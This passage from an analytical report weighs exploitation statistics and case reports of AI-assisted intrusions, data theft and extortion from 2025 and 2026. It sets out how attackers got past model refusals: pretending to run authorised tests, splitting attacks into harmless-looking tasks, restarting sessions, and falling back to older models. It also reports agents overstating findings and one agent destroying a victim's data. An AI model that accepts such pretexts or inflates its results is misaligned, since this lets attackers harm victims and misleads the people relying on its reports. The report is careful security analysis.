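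If the share stays at 1.4%, the number of exploited vulnerabilities still grows with the total. It would be 700 out of 50,000 vulnerabilities, or 1,400 out of 100,000. The share has been constant only within 2026. It was 1.9% in the first half of 2025, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), and has fallen from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023, according to Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026). The table combines these counts with the 2025 total of exploited vulnerabilities from VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026). The recorded total for the first half of 2026 is calculated from the other two figures in its row.

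| Period | Recorded vulnerabilities | First known use in an attack | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 48,150 | 884 | 1.8% |
| January to June 2026 | about 35,000 | 495 | 1.4% |
| January to 13 November 2026 | 100,222 | 1,363 | 1.4% |

Attackers had thus started using 54% more vulnerabilities than in all of 2025, with almost seven weeks of the year left. Most of the increase came after June. If VulnCheck counted the same way throughout, it added about 82 exploited vulnerabilities a month in the first half of the year and more than 190 a month afterwards. Garrity, of VulnCheck, judged the effect of AI to be "real but modest" and thought its dangers had been overhyped. That assessment was fair for the first half, when exploited vulnerabilities grew by 10% over the previous six months and recorded vulnerabilities by 45%, but it fits the later count less well.

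Some of the jump may come from how the records are kept. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of such figures, warns that these catalogues date a vulnerability by when it was listed, not when attackers began to use it. A company that works through old evidence can add many entries at once. Catalogues also differ greatly in what they include. For the first half of 2026, VulnCheck listed 495 exploited vulnerabilities, while the *Global Threat Intelligence Report* from Flashpoint, another security company, lists 239 and gives 82 for the US government's catalogue. Flashpoint also found that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed rose only 8%.

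AI is probably the main cause of the increase in recorded vulnerabilities. According to Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, VulnCheck thinks researchers used AI to find most of the year's new flaws. By early November, VulnCheck had directly credited Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in important software with 442 of them, less than half a percent of the total.

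APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), from the body that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, mentions other causes, including organisations clearing backlogs and open-source projects receiving close scrutiny for the first time. More organisations may also now issue catalogue numbers, which would raise the number of vulnerabilities recorded without affecting the number attacked. For this reason, Zero Day Clock does not divide the number attacked by the number recorded. The falling share is therefore poor evidence that software has become safer, and the number of exploited vulnerabilities is a better measure.

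Garrity also found that attackers had used 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 vulnerabilities that researchers had discovered with AI. This is close to the rate for all vulnerabilities, so flaws found with AI do not seem unusually attractive to attackers. The figure does not measure how often attackers use AI. Researchers reported these flaws so that software makers could fix them, but a criminal who finds a zero-day with a model has good reason to keep it out of the catalogue. An attacker can also use a model to exploit a flaw that a person found.

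The evidence on whether attackers are exploiting vulnerabilities faster is mixed. The median time from a vulnerability's publication to its first known use fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Yet attackers used only about 200 vulnerabilities within a month of publication, about as many as in 2024 and 2025, and the share they used on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%. If AI were already turning every newly published flaw into a working exploit within hours, that number and that share should both have risen sharply.

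More exploit code is appearing in public, though a lot of it is worthless. According to Peterson's *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (2026), VulnCheck's staff had reviewed over 17,800 published exploits and analyses by mid-August, 87% of their total for all of 2025. Fake exploits written by AI had become common for well-known vulnerabilities, but the most frequent reason for rejecting an entry was that it contained no exploit, often only a polished description.

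All these figures count vulnerabilities rather than victims, so each of the 1,363 entries may represent anything from a single break-in to a campaign against thousands of machines.

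## Case reports of targeted intrusion, theft and extortion

AI developers and security companies have published many reports on individual attacks since 2025. These reports give more detail about what happened to the victims than counts of accounts, files and vulnerabilities do. Attacks on victims chosen in advance are a harder test of a model's skill, because an attacker who wants to breach a particular ministry or company can't switch to an easier target when the model gets stuck.

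In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. The attacker got in through compromised remote-access connections, and people directed the work throughout. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described even this as a change from March 2025, when attackers were copying text out of a chat window to build malware and phishing messages.

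### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign in which the model did much more of the work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002 (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's label for people who misuse AI). The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful of successful intrusions". Some press coverage reported all the targets as breached. CyberScoop's article, for instance, opened by saying that the group had breached at least 30 organisations.

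The group had built a harness that split each attack into small jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude Code. Each job looked harmless by itself, and the operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies testing their clients' defences. Claude explored the target's network, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords on other machines and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. It relied mostly on standard open-source tools that professional testers also use.

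People chose the targets. They also had to approve the move from exploring a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords to get further in, and the final choice of data to take. In one example Anthropic gives, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying and analysing a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes on it.

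Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the volume and pace of the requests, which peaked at several operations per second, faster than anyone could type. It does not explain how it weighted different tasks. By time alone, the human share in the two examples was only about 3 to 5%, assuming the shorter human times go with the shorter model times.

These percentages exclude the work of building the harness. Klein told CyberScoop that people did this work and that it was the hardest part. The 80 to 90% figure describes a single attack once the system was running, so it overstates the model's share of the whole project. But the group could reuse the harness for each new target, so the human work per target would fall as the campaign grew. Klein thought the same campaign would have taken a team of about ten without AI.

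Claude also made things up and often overstated its findings, claiming to have passwords that did not work or presenting public information as an important discovery. GTG-1002 wanted access to particular organisations, so its operators had to check Claude's claims, whereas someone attacking thousands of small firms can ignore such errors. Checking takes some of the skilled labour that the model was supposed to save. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

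### The dispute over the evidence

Several security specialists complained that they couldn't check Anthropic's account. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, pointed out that the company had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's servers, that other organisations can use to search their own records for the same intruder. He added that the techniques were all familiar and that existing products could detect them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology companies and research laboratories.

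Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cyber security agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but asked which tasks AI had sped up, which ones ordinary tools could have done just as well, and how often people had to step in. Anthropic's account lists the points at which people gave approval, but not how many times they corrected the model or abandoned an attempt.

SC Media noted that claims of this size usually come with published indicators, third-party confirmation and statements from government agencies. MITRE ATT&CK has since added an entry for the campaign, but it adds no independent confirmation because it cites the same single source for every technique and closely follows the wording of Anthropic's report. Its attribution is more cautious than the report's, describing the group only as having a "likely China nexus".

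Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at the technology company Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a model from an American company, which was likely to notice, when they could have used a private one. She suggested that they had wanted to be noticed, as a message to the US government.

Later cases make this explanation less necessary. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes Russian spies and a Chinese-speaking group who also used Claude and had nothing obvious to gain from being caught. They may have chosen it because they thought it was the best tool available. The report also lists indicators of compromise for several cases, which partly answers Beaumont's complaint.

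The later cases and AISI's tests, in which models took over whole simulated networks, also make it more believable that a model could do most of the work in an intrusion. But they do not confirm what happened in September 2025. Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 does not name any victims, so outsiders still cannot ask them what the intruders took.

### Three operations from 2026

Anthropic's September report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no cyberattacks run on its more capable Fable and Mythos models. Three of the cases involved targets chosen in advance.

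| | GTG-20006 | GTG-10007 | GTG-50029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Russian espionage group | Chinese-speaking group, probably in Changsha | One French-speaking political hacker |
| Targets | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | About 50 organisations in many industries, and several governments | 42 political parties, media outlets, think tanks and software suppliers |
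| Known access | Email from at least eight organisations, plus several other break-ins | An education company, a retailer and a government agency | Internal systems of at least 14 targets |
| Stolen data | Hundreds of gigabytes, including over 300,000 national identity records | Student data, and citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses | 12 to 26 gigabytes, including about 140,000 records that covered users' political opinions |
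| Human work | Choosing targets and adjusting the automated workflows | Building the system, reading its results and joining in some intrusions | Choosing targets and directing the agents |
| Model's work | Phishing, running commands in networks, sorting stolen data, rewriting malware | Searching for zero-days, scouting targets, moving through networks | Exploring sites, writing exploits, checking findings, building a search engine |

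GTG-20006 was probably skilled before it had AI. Anthropic says its findings fit public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments connect to Russia's foreign intelligence service. GTG-20006 exported the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts. It also stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built, which revealed the manufacturer's suppliers and an unannounced product. From a government technology authority in North Africa, it stole identity records and registry data on more than half a million companies.

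The group also broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, to direct guests to its own servers and try to infect their phones and laptops. It was particularly interested in people connected with Ukraine, including officials and drone manufacturers. Microsoft had described the same method in July 2026, which gives this part of Anthropic's report some outside support.

People in GTG-20006 still made each targeting decision, but they had automated much of the rest. When a security product began to detect one of the group's programs, AI agents rewrote the program until the product no longer detected it. Defenders have relied on attackers losing time and money each time someone identifies their malware. Anthropic argues that AI has shifted this burden back to defenders, "at least in theory", but gives no figures for how quickly the agents worked or how often they succeeded.

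GTG-20006 is evidence against the prediction that AI would do little for states, which was made by Carlini and colleagues and by Murray and colleagues' simulated experts. The group had skilled staff and still chose to use Claude, from reconnaissance to data theft. The case does not show how much the group gained, because it might have stolen the same data with more people, whom a state could probably have supplied.

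GTG-10007 appeared to have fewer resources. Anthropic identified two of its members as computing undergraduates at a university in Hunan province. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was applying for an offensive operations job at another. Because they had training, the case does not show what a complete beginner could do. Anthropic calls the operation espionage and says the material it collected matched state priorities, but does not say who, if anyone, ordered it.

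The group's most worrying work was its search for zero-days. Its agents examined security products around the clock, wrote exploits for suspected flaws and tested them on the group's own copies. One search turned up more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group confirmed several flaws in a major security product in its own laboratory and produced working exploits for several families of network equipment. It then tried to break into the same kind of equipment at several governments, but Anthropic does not say whether any attempt succeeded.

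Because the group kept these flaws to itself, they would be missing from Garrity's count of AI-discovered vulnerabilities. But they may not all be real, and Claude often overstated its findings for GTG-1002.

Anthropic states that GTG-10007's hands-on work was "exclusively" against victims in China, yet the citizens' records came from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Perhaps the agents took those records without human direction. If so, that would be one of the more important facts in the case, and Anthropic does not mention it.

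GTG-50029, a lone hacker, is the clearest example of AI substituting for a team. In the spring of 2026, the hacker gained internal access to at least a third of the 42 targets. The stolen material included lists of party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and student applications, some from children. The hacker and Claude developed an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a widely used program for running websites. The exploit worked on at least four sites. The hacker also tampered with one media outlet's website to collect information from thousands of readers' browsers while looking for a way into the editors' accounts.

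The hacker then combined the stolen data with tens of millions of records from older leaks, including national health numbers, and published a search engine that Claude had helped build. Anyone on the dark web could use it to look up people linked to the targeted political movement by name. An estimate of ransoms or repair bills would not include this harm, and the victims can't undo it by changing a password.

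The hacker wanted to expose opponents rather than make money, and paid almost nothing for the model because they had stolen other customers' access keys. This fits the earlier argument that AI may matter most for attackers with a political motive and few resources. However, Anthropic does not say how skilled the hacker already was, so it is unclear whether the model saved an experienced programmer time or helped a beginner produce an exploit they could not have written without it.

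The lone hacker's success rate was apparently higher than GTG-1002's, but the two rates are a poor measure of relative skill because a party's website is usually easier to break into than a large technology company, and the two reports may count break-ins differently. The most automated attacks also weren't the most harmful. Anthropic says a person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises in its September report.

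### Aur0ra's chat logs

Aur0ra, a new ransomware gang with Russian-speaking members, accidentally exposed records of its AI use by leaving a server open to the internet. On the server, the Israeli security company Gambit found 28 chat sessions with the agent in Cursor, a coding assistant now owned by SpaceX. Reuters read parts of the logs while they were still online, and Claims Journal carried its story in August 2026.

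The logs run from 8 April to 21 May 2026 and concern at least seven companies. Reuters identified six of them, including a Belgian maker of cleaning products, a German garage door manufacturer and a Scottish body that certifies helicopter landing sites. None of the six replied to questions from Reuters. Reuters could not determine how much the agent had contributed to the break-ins, or whether every break-in had led to data theft and a ransom demand.

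The hacker directed every stage, typing short orders such as "Find any working passwords," and the agent carried them out or suggested what to try next. According to Gambit, the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It refused a few times, but the hacker could nearly always get past a refusal by starting again and insisting that the attack was part of a test. The agent accepted this claim in its recorded reasoning: "This is a test environment, so it is legal."

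Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, said the agent "probably" made the hackers 30, 40 or 50% faster. This was an informed guess made in conversation, since nobody timed the gang with and without the agent. At the 50% figure, a 30-hour job would take 20 hours if he meant working speed, or 15 if he meant time saved. Under the break-even rule, the threshold for a worthwhile victim would fall by at most a third or a half, which would help a gang but would not make corner shops worth attacking.

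Most of the agent's commands failed at the first attempt, according to investigators quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations*. Some worked after several corrections and others never did. This fits the same model's PACEbench results, which were weakest when it had to go through one machine to reach another. Aur0ra's hackers compensated, sometimes by giving it stolen logins or a connection they had already opened into the victim's network.

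UltraViolet Cyber's *Threat Advisory* (2026) summarises the findings of CloudSEK, a Singapore security company that also studied the server. CloudSEK counted activity by Aur0ra against more than 20 organisations in nine countries between April and July. The gang had gained broad control of the network at 17 of them, and four of the victims later appeared on its extortion site. CloudSEK did not say in how many of these attacks the gang had used AI, so the total number of victims is a poor measure of what AI added.

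### The Taiwan intrusion

On 12 August 2026 Dream, another Israeli security company, announced that AI agents had stolen passwords and other data from an Asian government the month before. Dream had recovered the agents' working files but would not share them with Reuters or name the government. The Financial Times identified it as Taiwan's. The next day Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed that hackers had used AI agents against government agencies in July (Blanchard and Satter, 2026, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*).

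Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs gave few details at first, but its monthly security bulletin for July, *資通安全網路月報* (2026), adds some. It reports that hackers used open-source AI agents to attack government websites, broke into a cloud service and leaked data from it. At some sites they used existing weaknesses. The table compares the ministry's account with what the press and other companies reported from Dream's account.

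| | Dream's account | The ministry's account |
|---|---|---|
| Role of AI | Up to eight agents at once, in 12 waves over about four days | A mixture of manual work and AI agents |
| Damage | At least 85 accounts compromised and more than 2,500 personnel records taken | Data leaked from a cloud service; no numbers |
| Targets | Government systems including the justice ministry, then the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies | Government agencies and their websites |
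| Origin | A Chinese-language operator, with no link to a particular state or group | Overseas; no country named |

The two accounts agree that the attackers used agents against the government and that data got out. The ministry has not confirmed how many accounts or records the attackers took, or whether they reached the nuclear safety agency and the energy companies. Blanchard and Satter write that the agents scanned the nuclear agency for vulnerabilities, but not that they broke in. According to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026), the ministry said it had established the scope of the attacks, so it may have its own figures.

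Some later accounts go further than the official statements. *The Agentic AI threat cluster* (2026), by the American security company Tenable, presents Dream's numbers as confirmed by the ministry. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) is right that the ministry confirmed an attack, but the ministry described manual work combined with agents, which does not support "fully autonomous". Tenable calls the attack "near-autonomous" because people chose the targets, set the goals and put the system together. They also reportedly persuaded the underlying model that it was carrying out an authorised test, as GTG-1002 and Aur0ra had.

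The evidence about who carried out the attack is weak. Dream relied on the operators' internal messages, which were in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, whereas the stolen Taiwanese files used traditional characters. Tenable notes that no second company has confirmed a link to a Chinese state body. It considers a contractor close to the state or a patriotic hacker most likely, but does not rule out the state itself or someone posing as Chinese. SecurityBrief Asia adds that the attackers built their system from public models and open-source agent software, so its design is little help in identifying its owner.

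The ministry's bulletin also lists 145 security incidents reported by government bodies in July, 62 of which were exercises. The total was 38% lower than in July 2025. The use of agents had not visibly caused a surge in government break-ins, though one month is too short to establish a trend, and a single AI-run campaign may count as one incident or as several.

### Limits of company case reports

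Nearly all public information about these attacks comes from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. In its report on GTG-1002, Anthropic argues that the abilities attackers misused also make Claude crucial for defence, and Tenable recommends its own products in its analysis of the Taiwan attack. A dramatic attack is good publicity for the company that detected it. But an AI developer also has a reason to play down such cases, because they show its safeguards failing. It is therefore hard to say in which direction Anthropic's account is likely to be biased. It is safer to rely on details that someone else has checked, such as the victims Reuters identified or the ministry's statement about the cloud service.

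The cases were also selected because they are unusual. Anthropic writes that those in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. GTG-1002, for example, had the highest possible risk score in Guru and colleagues' study. Even a long series of such reports would not show how often attackers succeed with AI, because nobody publishes case studies of attackers who quickly give up.

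The published cases may be more dramatic than ordinary misuse and still leave out some of the most dangerous attackers. Gambit learned about Aur0ra's methods only because the gang had left a server exposed. A more careful group using an open-weight model would probably not appear in any such report.

Another problem is that models wrote much of the evidence. Claude invented results for GTG-1002, and Cursor's agent rated one planned attack's chance of success "VERY HIGH". An investigator can mistake a model's false claim for a successful break-in. Anthropic says it validated the handful of intrusions by GTG-1002, but it doesn't explain how it arrived at most of the figures in its September report. Dream based its count of 85 accounts on files that the agents had generated, so that figure calls for the same caution.

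None of the reports can show what the attackers would have achieved without AI. Anthropic tries to judge how much AI helped from the speed, scale and depth of an operation, but it has no record of the same people doing the same work by hand. It acknowledges that the attacks relied on methods that predate AI, such as using stolen passwords, phishing and exploiting unpatched equipment.

The investigators' estimates of the uplift also differ. Sela thought AI made Aur0ra's hackers up to 50% faster, whereas Klein thought it let GTG-1002 do the work of about ten people. Both could be right, because Aur0ra's hackers gave an agent one order at a time, while GTG-1002 had built a system that ran many copies at once. If so, Aur0ra could have carried on more slowly without the model, but GTG-1002 would have needed a larger team, which a state can recruit but a lone hacker like GTG-50029 usually cannot.

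## Case reports of mass attacks on whoever is vulnerable

An attacker who will rob anyone can abandon a difficult target and try the next one. Carlini and colleagues expected AI to suit this kind of attack, because attackers can still profit from a model that usually fails if each attempt is cheap. Several reports from 2026 give success rates and costs for such attempts.

### The campaign against online shops

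On 19 October 2026, the security company NorForge and Reuters reported that a Chinese-speaking hacker had used AI agents to break into the websites of more than 100 companies. The attacks began on 25 September, and by mid-October the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 shopping sites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. *Exclusive-How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (Satter, 2026) named the farm equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and the engine manufacturer Cummins among the victims.

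The agents ran on Cairn, an open-source harness. Its users set a target and a goal, and can follow the agents' progress on a web page. Some users had left this page open to anyone. Snorre Fagerland's *Inside Cairn* (2026), NorForge's own report, counts more than 20 open pages that probably belonged to criminals. Fourteen of them, with over 1,100 attack projects, seemed to have the same owner. Satter describes this owner as one hacker, while Fagerland describes a group.

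The hacker had apparently automated the choice of targets too. A typical task covered shops with a certain amount of traffic in the four countries, and included a note that a program had checked that they took orders. The hacker described the preferred methods of attack in fewer than 100 Chinese characters and left the rest to the agents.

A successful break-in took about 23 hours on average. At that rate, 100 of them would take 2,300 hours, more than a full-time employee works in a year, and the agents finished in about three weeks. In one case they found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they looked for related systems and found a control panel. They spent hours on it until they reported that they could run commands on the server. The models that Liu and colleagues tested at the start of the year often got stuck at this point.

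Nobody has established how much the hacker stole. Deere told Reuters it had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. SharkNinja said the hacker had reached only a separate site with product support information, and Cummins was investigating a report about a site run by a supplier. Two smaller companies also acknowledged break-ins, and the other victims did not reply. Fagerland thinks the hacker aimed to gain lasting access to shops and payment systems and make money from it later, so the main losses may not have happened yet.

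The open pages also put the victims at risk from other criminals. The pages displayed hundreds of passwords and other secrets, and an automated check classed 11% of these as valid, according to Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026).

The total of 100 companies is less certain than the named cases. NorForge confirmed some of the break-ins directly. Reuters identified victims from the hacker's Cairn records, but AI agents wrote those records and may have overstated their successes, as Claude did when it worked for GTG-1002.

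The hacker appeared to use both DeepSeek and Claude Code. Claude Code is a harness that can run other companies' models, as it did in Yu and colleagues' trial, so this does not prove that the hacker used a Claude model.

*AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026) reports that at least three attackers used Cairn for lasting access or financial theft. Of the other attackers Fagerland watched, one stole credit card data and another tried to use agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange. Cairn's author wrote on X that the platform was not designed for hacking.

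### Four dollars an attempt

Fagerland estimated that the campaign had used about $5,000 worth of model time. With the rounded totals, this gives:

success rate = 100 / 1,200 ≈ 8%

cost per attempt = $5,000 / 1,200 ≈ $4

cost per breach = $5,000 / 100 = $50

Under the break-even rule, the hacker could cover the cost of the models if the average breached company yielded more than $50.

However, the $5,000 is an estimate, because NorForge could not see how much the agents had actually used the models, according to Radar Digital. NorForge estimated about $5 for each project, including failures, and a success rate of about 10%, which also comes to $50 per breach. This does not independently confirm the $50 figure, because both calculations start from the same estimate of model use. Even if the true cost were three times as high, a breach would cost only $150.

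The true success rate could be higher, since attempts still running when Reuters counted them could have succeeded later, or lower, if some reported successes were false. NorForge also warned that the groups it watched differed on when a job counted as complete.

A low cost per breach does not make every breach profitable. The calculation counts a site that holds only product manuals the same as a shop's payment page, though a thief can probably do little with the manuals. It also leaves out the hacker's servers, the time spent setting up the system, and the work of turning access into money.

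### Stolen cards

A month earlier, Gambit had reported a similar campaign with better cost records and much clearer losses. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) was based on a server the attacker had used. The attacker's account record showed $7,006 spent on AI models in the four weeks to 25 August. The attacker then used the models about twice as heavily for three more weeks, so Sela estimated the total at $12,000 to $18,000.

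The attacker had also reviewed the costs and found that 101 completed scans averaged $25.46 each, ranging from about $3 to $79. The title's "$25 a company" is therefore the cost of examining a company, whether or not the agents got in. Between 10 and 15 September, the attacker started 105 attack projects and breached at least 27 companies to some degree. If all 27 breaches came from those projects, about a quarter of the projects succeeded, and at $25 a target each success cost about $100. The $100 figure is rough because the cost review covered scans, which were a different stage of the work from the September attacks.

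The attacker took at least 600,000 unexpired card records from two companies and planted code on five companies' websites to steal customers' card details. In at least one case, an agent's clean-up routine destroyed the victim's data. Card thieves have good reason to avoid this, because a shop that stops working takes no more payments and its owner starts investigating. As with NotPetya, the damage was not limited to what served the attacker's aims.

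Sela describes the harnesses as running almost unattended, though the attacker typed 1,951 instructions, only a few per target, into the one that coordinated the campaign. The coordinating agent used Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, after newer ones refused. DeepSeek and GLM models, both Chinese, did most of the searching and breaking in.

Some of Sela's evidence also consists of agents' claims. He accepted these only after checking a substantial part against the stolen data and the code on victims' websites, so his count is more reliable than one based on the claims alone.

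In November an attacker went after companies that handle payments for many businesses. SOCRadar's *AI Agents Breach Payment Processors* (2026) reports that AI agents breached three of them and that the attacker stole 737,793 card numbers. ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026) reports that the attacker had searched 26 payment and affiliate providers in nine days, at about $3 each.

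Just over half of the cards had not expired, and a quarter came with their security codes. SOCRadar had not seen the cards for sale. It has only medium confidence that Cairn's agents extracted the card data, so the case is weaker evidence of autonomous theft than the headlines suggest.

The three campaigns may not be independent cases, because one group could be behind more than one of them. All three involved Cairn, and the first two had Chinese-language instructions and targeted online shops.

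### An agent that failed

In July 2026 Unit 42 published an account of a much less successful agent. A Chinese-speaking hacker connected a DeepSeek model to an open-source harness and gave it orders through a messaging app. The hacker tried to exploit more than 460 targets, some with the agent and some by hand.

The hacker, not the agent, carried out every confirmed breach in what Unit 42 calls an "autonomous hacking campaign". Working manually, the hacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. These 14 confirmed successes amount to about 3% of the targets.

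Records of one session, on 7 May, show why. The agent chose a program with a known flaw and found 84 copies of it online. One copy was a vulnerable version, but the attack needed a setting that its owner had not enabled. The agent decided the program was not worth more effort, compared ten kinds of software and switched to one with about 647,000 installations. It checked some 40 of them and found three vulnerable versions, but these required a login that blocked the attack. It then scanned at least 50 more and found nothing it could use.

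The agent seems to have been further from succeeding than Unit 42 concludes. Unit 42 considers the failure narrow because only the owners' settings had stopped the agent, but the agent considered well over 100 installations without finding one that met the conditions, which suggests that such installations were uncommon. The hacker got in by choosing other flaws to exploit.

The agent was better at narrowing down its targets. Unit 42 writes that the agent did "hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in mere minutes", but doesn't explain how it estimated the hours.

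AI may also have contributed to the manual breaches. The hacker had given Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, access to the folders used to develop exploits, but Unit 42 found no surviving chat logs. The hacker had deleted a list of targets from another round of attacks, so there may have been more than 14 victims.

The agents in the autumn campaigns also ran partly on DeepSeek models and did much better. They may have had newer versions, but they also worked differently. In the May session, the agent took someone else's published exploit and looked for machines it would work on. Cairn's agents started with a website and sometimes spent a day or more looking for any way in. This takes far more model time, which is now cheap enough for attackers to use on ordinary shops.

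### Attackers with little skill

A low success rate matters less when the attack is very simple. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a Russian-speaking attacker, or perhaps a small group, who got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. A firewall controls the traffic entering and leaving a network, so its settings are useful to an intruder. These firewalls had weak passwords, no second proof of identity and a login page that anyone on the internet could reach, so the attacker got in without exploiting any flaw in the devices themselves.

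Criminals were guessing passwords automatically long before AI, so the number of firewalls compromised is weak evidence that AI made the attacker more capable. AI probably made more difference once the attacker was inside. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write programs, including ones that sorted the stolen settings, and to plan the next steps inside victims' networks. In one case, the attacker gave a model the full layout of a victim's network, with working passwords, and asked how to get further into it.

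At several organisations, the attacker took control of the system that manages staff accounts and copied its entire password database. The attacker also targeted backup servers, which suggests preparation for ransomware, but AWS reports no ransom demands.

AWS rates the attacker's own skill as low to medium. The attacker couldn't fix an exploit that failed or adapt a plan to an unexpected network, and usually moved on when a target had installed its updates. AWS argues that an operation of this scale would previously have required a larger and more skilled team. That may be true of the programming, but AWS doesn't compare this attacker with a similar one who had no AI.

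An agent can do some of the repairing and adapting itself. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* examines more than 1,000 sessions from an attacker who breached at least 14 companies. He mostly used Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and made limited use of Codex. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports that his instructions were often vague, and that the agent worked out which services to examine, wrote the exploits and collected the data.

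The attacker presented the work as authorised testing, as GTG-1002 and Aur0ra had done. The two agents recorded only ten policy violations across all those sessions. Most came when he asked how to make money from stolen data, which is hard to pass off as part of a security test.

This is probably the best real example of what Sperisen and colleagues predicted, that someone with little knowledge could attack companies by directing an agent. It doesn't show that a complete beginner could do so, because the attacker had at least learned to run agents on other people's servers, and he worked from stolen copies of Claude Code, one of which had belonged to a software developer.

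The attacker may also have earned nothing. Claude estimated the stolen data's value and suggested ways to profit from it, but the logs contain no confirmed sale, ransom or theft of money. This fits Hughes and colleagues' view that cashing out is harder to scale than code.

### Many victims through one supplier

An attacker can also reach many companies by breaking into one they all use. Anthropic describes several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One of them breached a company that provides online software and used this access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate then copied login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. These tokens let their holder into an account without a password. Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all the work.

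Another attack on a software supplier exposed data from thousands of its customers. Claude played a supporting role by helping the attacker understand the supplier's systems and build tools to copy data in bulk. The attacker also claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies after breaking into and extorting them. If so, the companies rewarded an extortionist as a helpful tester, which illustrates how hard it is to distinguish legitimate testers from criminals.

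A French-speaking affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code. The affiliate used these, along with keys from a second automated search, to get into most of the companies he or she is confirmed to have breached.

The affiliates began stealing data in bulk from one software company within hours of first getting access. At another victim, they went from a single stolen key to full control of the cloud systems in about three hours. They also took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to force the company to pay.

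The attacker had to defeat only the supplier's defences to reach about 200 customers, who could do little about it. Change Healthcare's customers were in much the same position, although the damage there came from a service outage rather than stolen data.

### How the campaigns compare

| Campaign | Operator's skill | Models | Targets and breaches | Known loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shops (Fagerland; Satter) | Unclear | DeepSeek; Claude Code, model unknown | More than 100 companies from over 1,200 sites, about 8% | Largely unknown |
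| Online retailers (Sela) | Unclear | DeepSeek, GLM, Claude Opus 4.6 | At least 27 companies in a week with 105 projects, about 26% | 600,000 card records; data destroyed at one or more victims |
| Unit 42's hacker | Describes himself or herself as a security researcher | DeepSeek for the agent | Over 460 targets; 14 manual breaches (3%), none by the agent | Data from three organisations |
| Firewalls (AWS) | Low to medium | At least two commercial services | Over 600 devices; number tried unknown | Password databases |
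| OALABS's attacker | Low | Claude Opus 4.5, some GPT-5.2-Codex | At least 14 companies; number tried unknown | Company data; no confirmed profit |
| ShinyHunters affiliate | Anthropic calls such attackers "advanced" | Claude | One supplier, about 200 customers | Customers' data |

The success rates are not a ranking of the models, because a password that opens a firewall, a foothold on a product support site and a stolen customer database each count as one success. The attackers also chose their targets differently, so the rates of 8% and 26% may depend as much on the shops as on the agents.

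The number of breaches is also a poor guide to harm. Break-ins at more than 100 companies led to little confirmed theft, while three payment companies lost over 700,000 card numbers. Attackers who make many low-effort attempts will occasionally break into a company that holds other people's data, and most of the damage may come from those few cases.

A beginner with an agent can now break into some companies, but an expert with one still seems to achieve much more, and the table does not show otherwise. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, studied attackers' AI records in August 2026. It found that some attackers ended up with tools that did little and that they could hardly improve, while sophisticated ones built effective attack systems or collected zero-days to sell.

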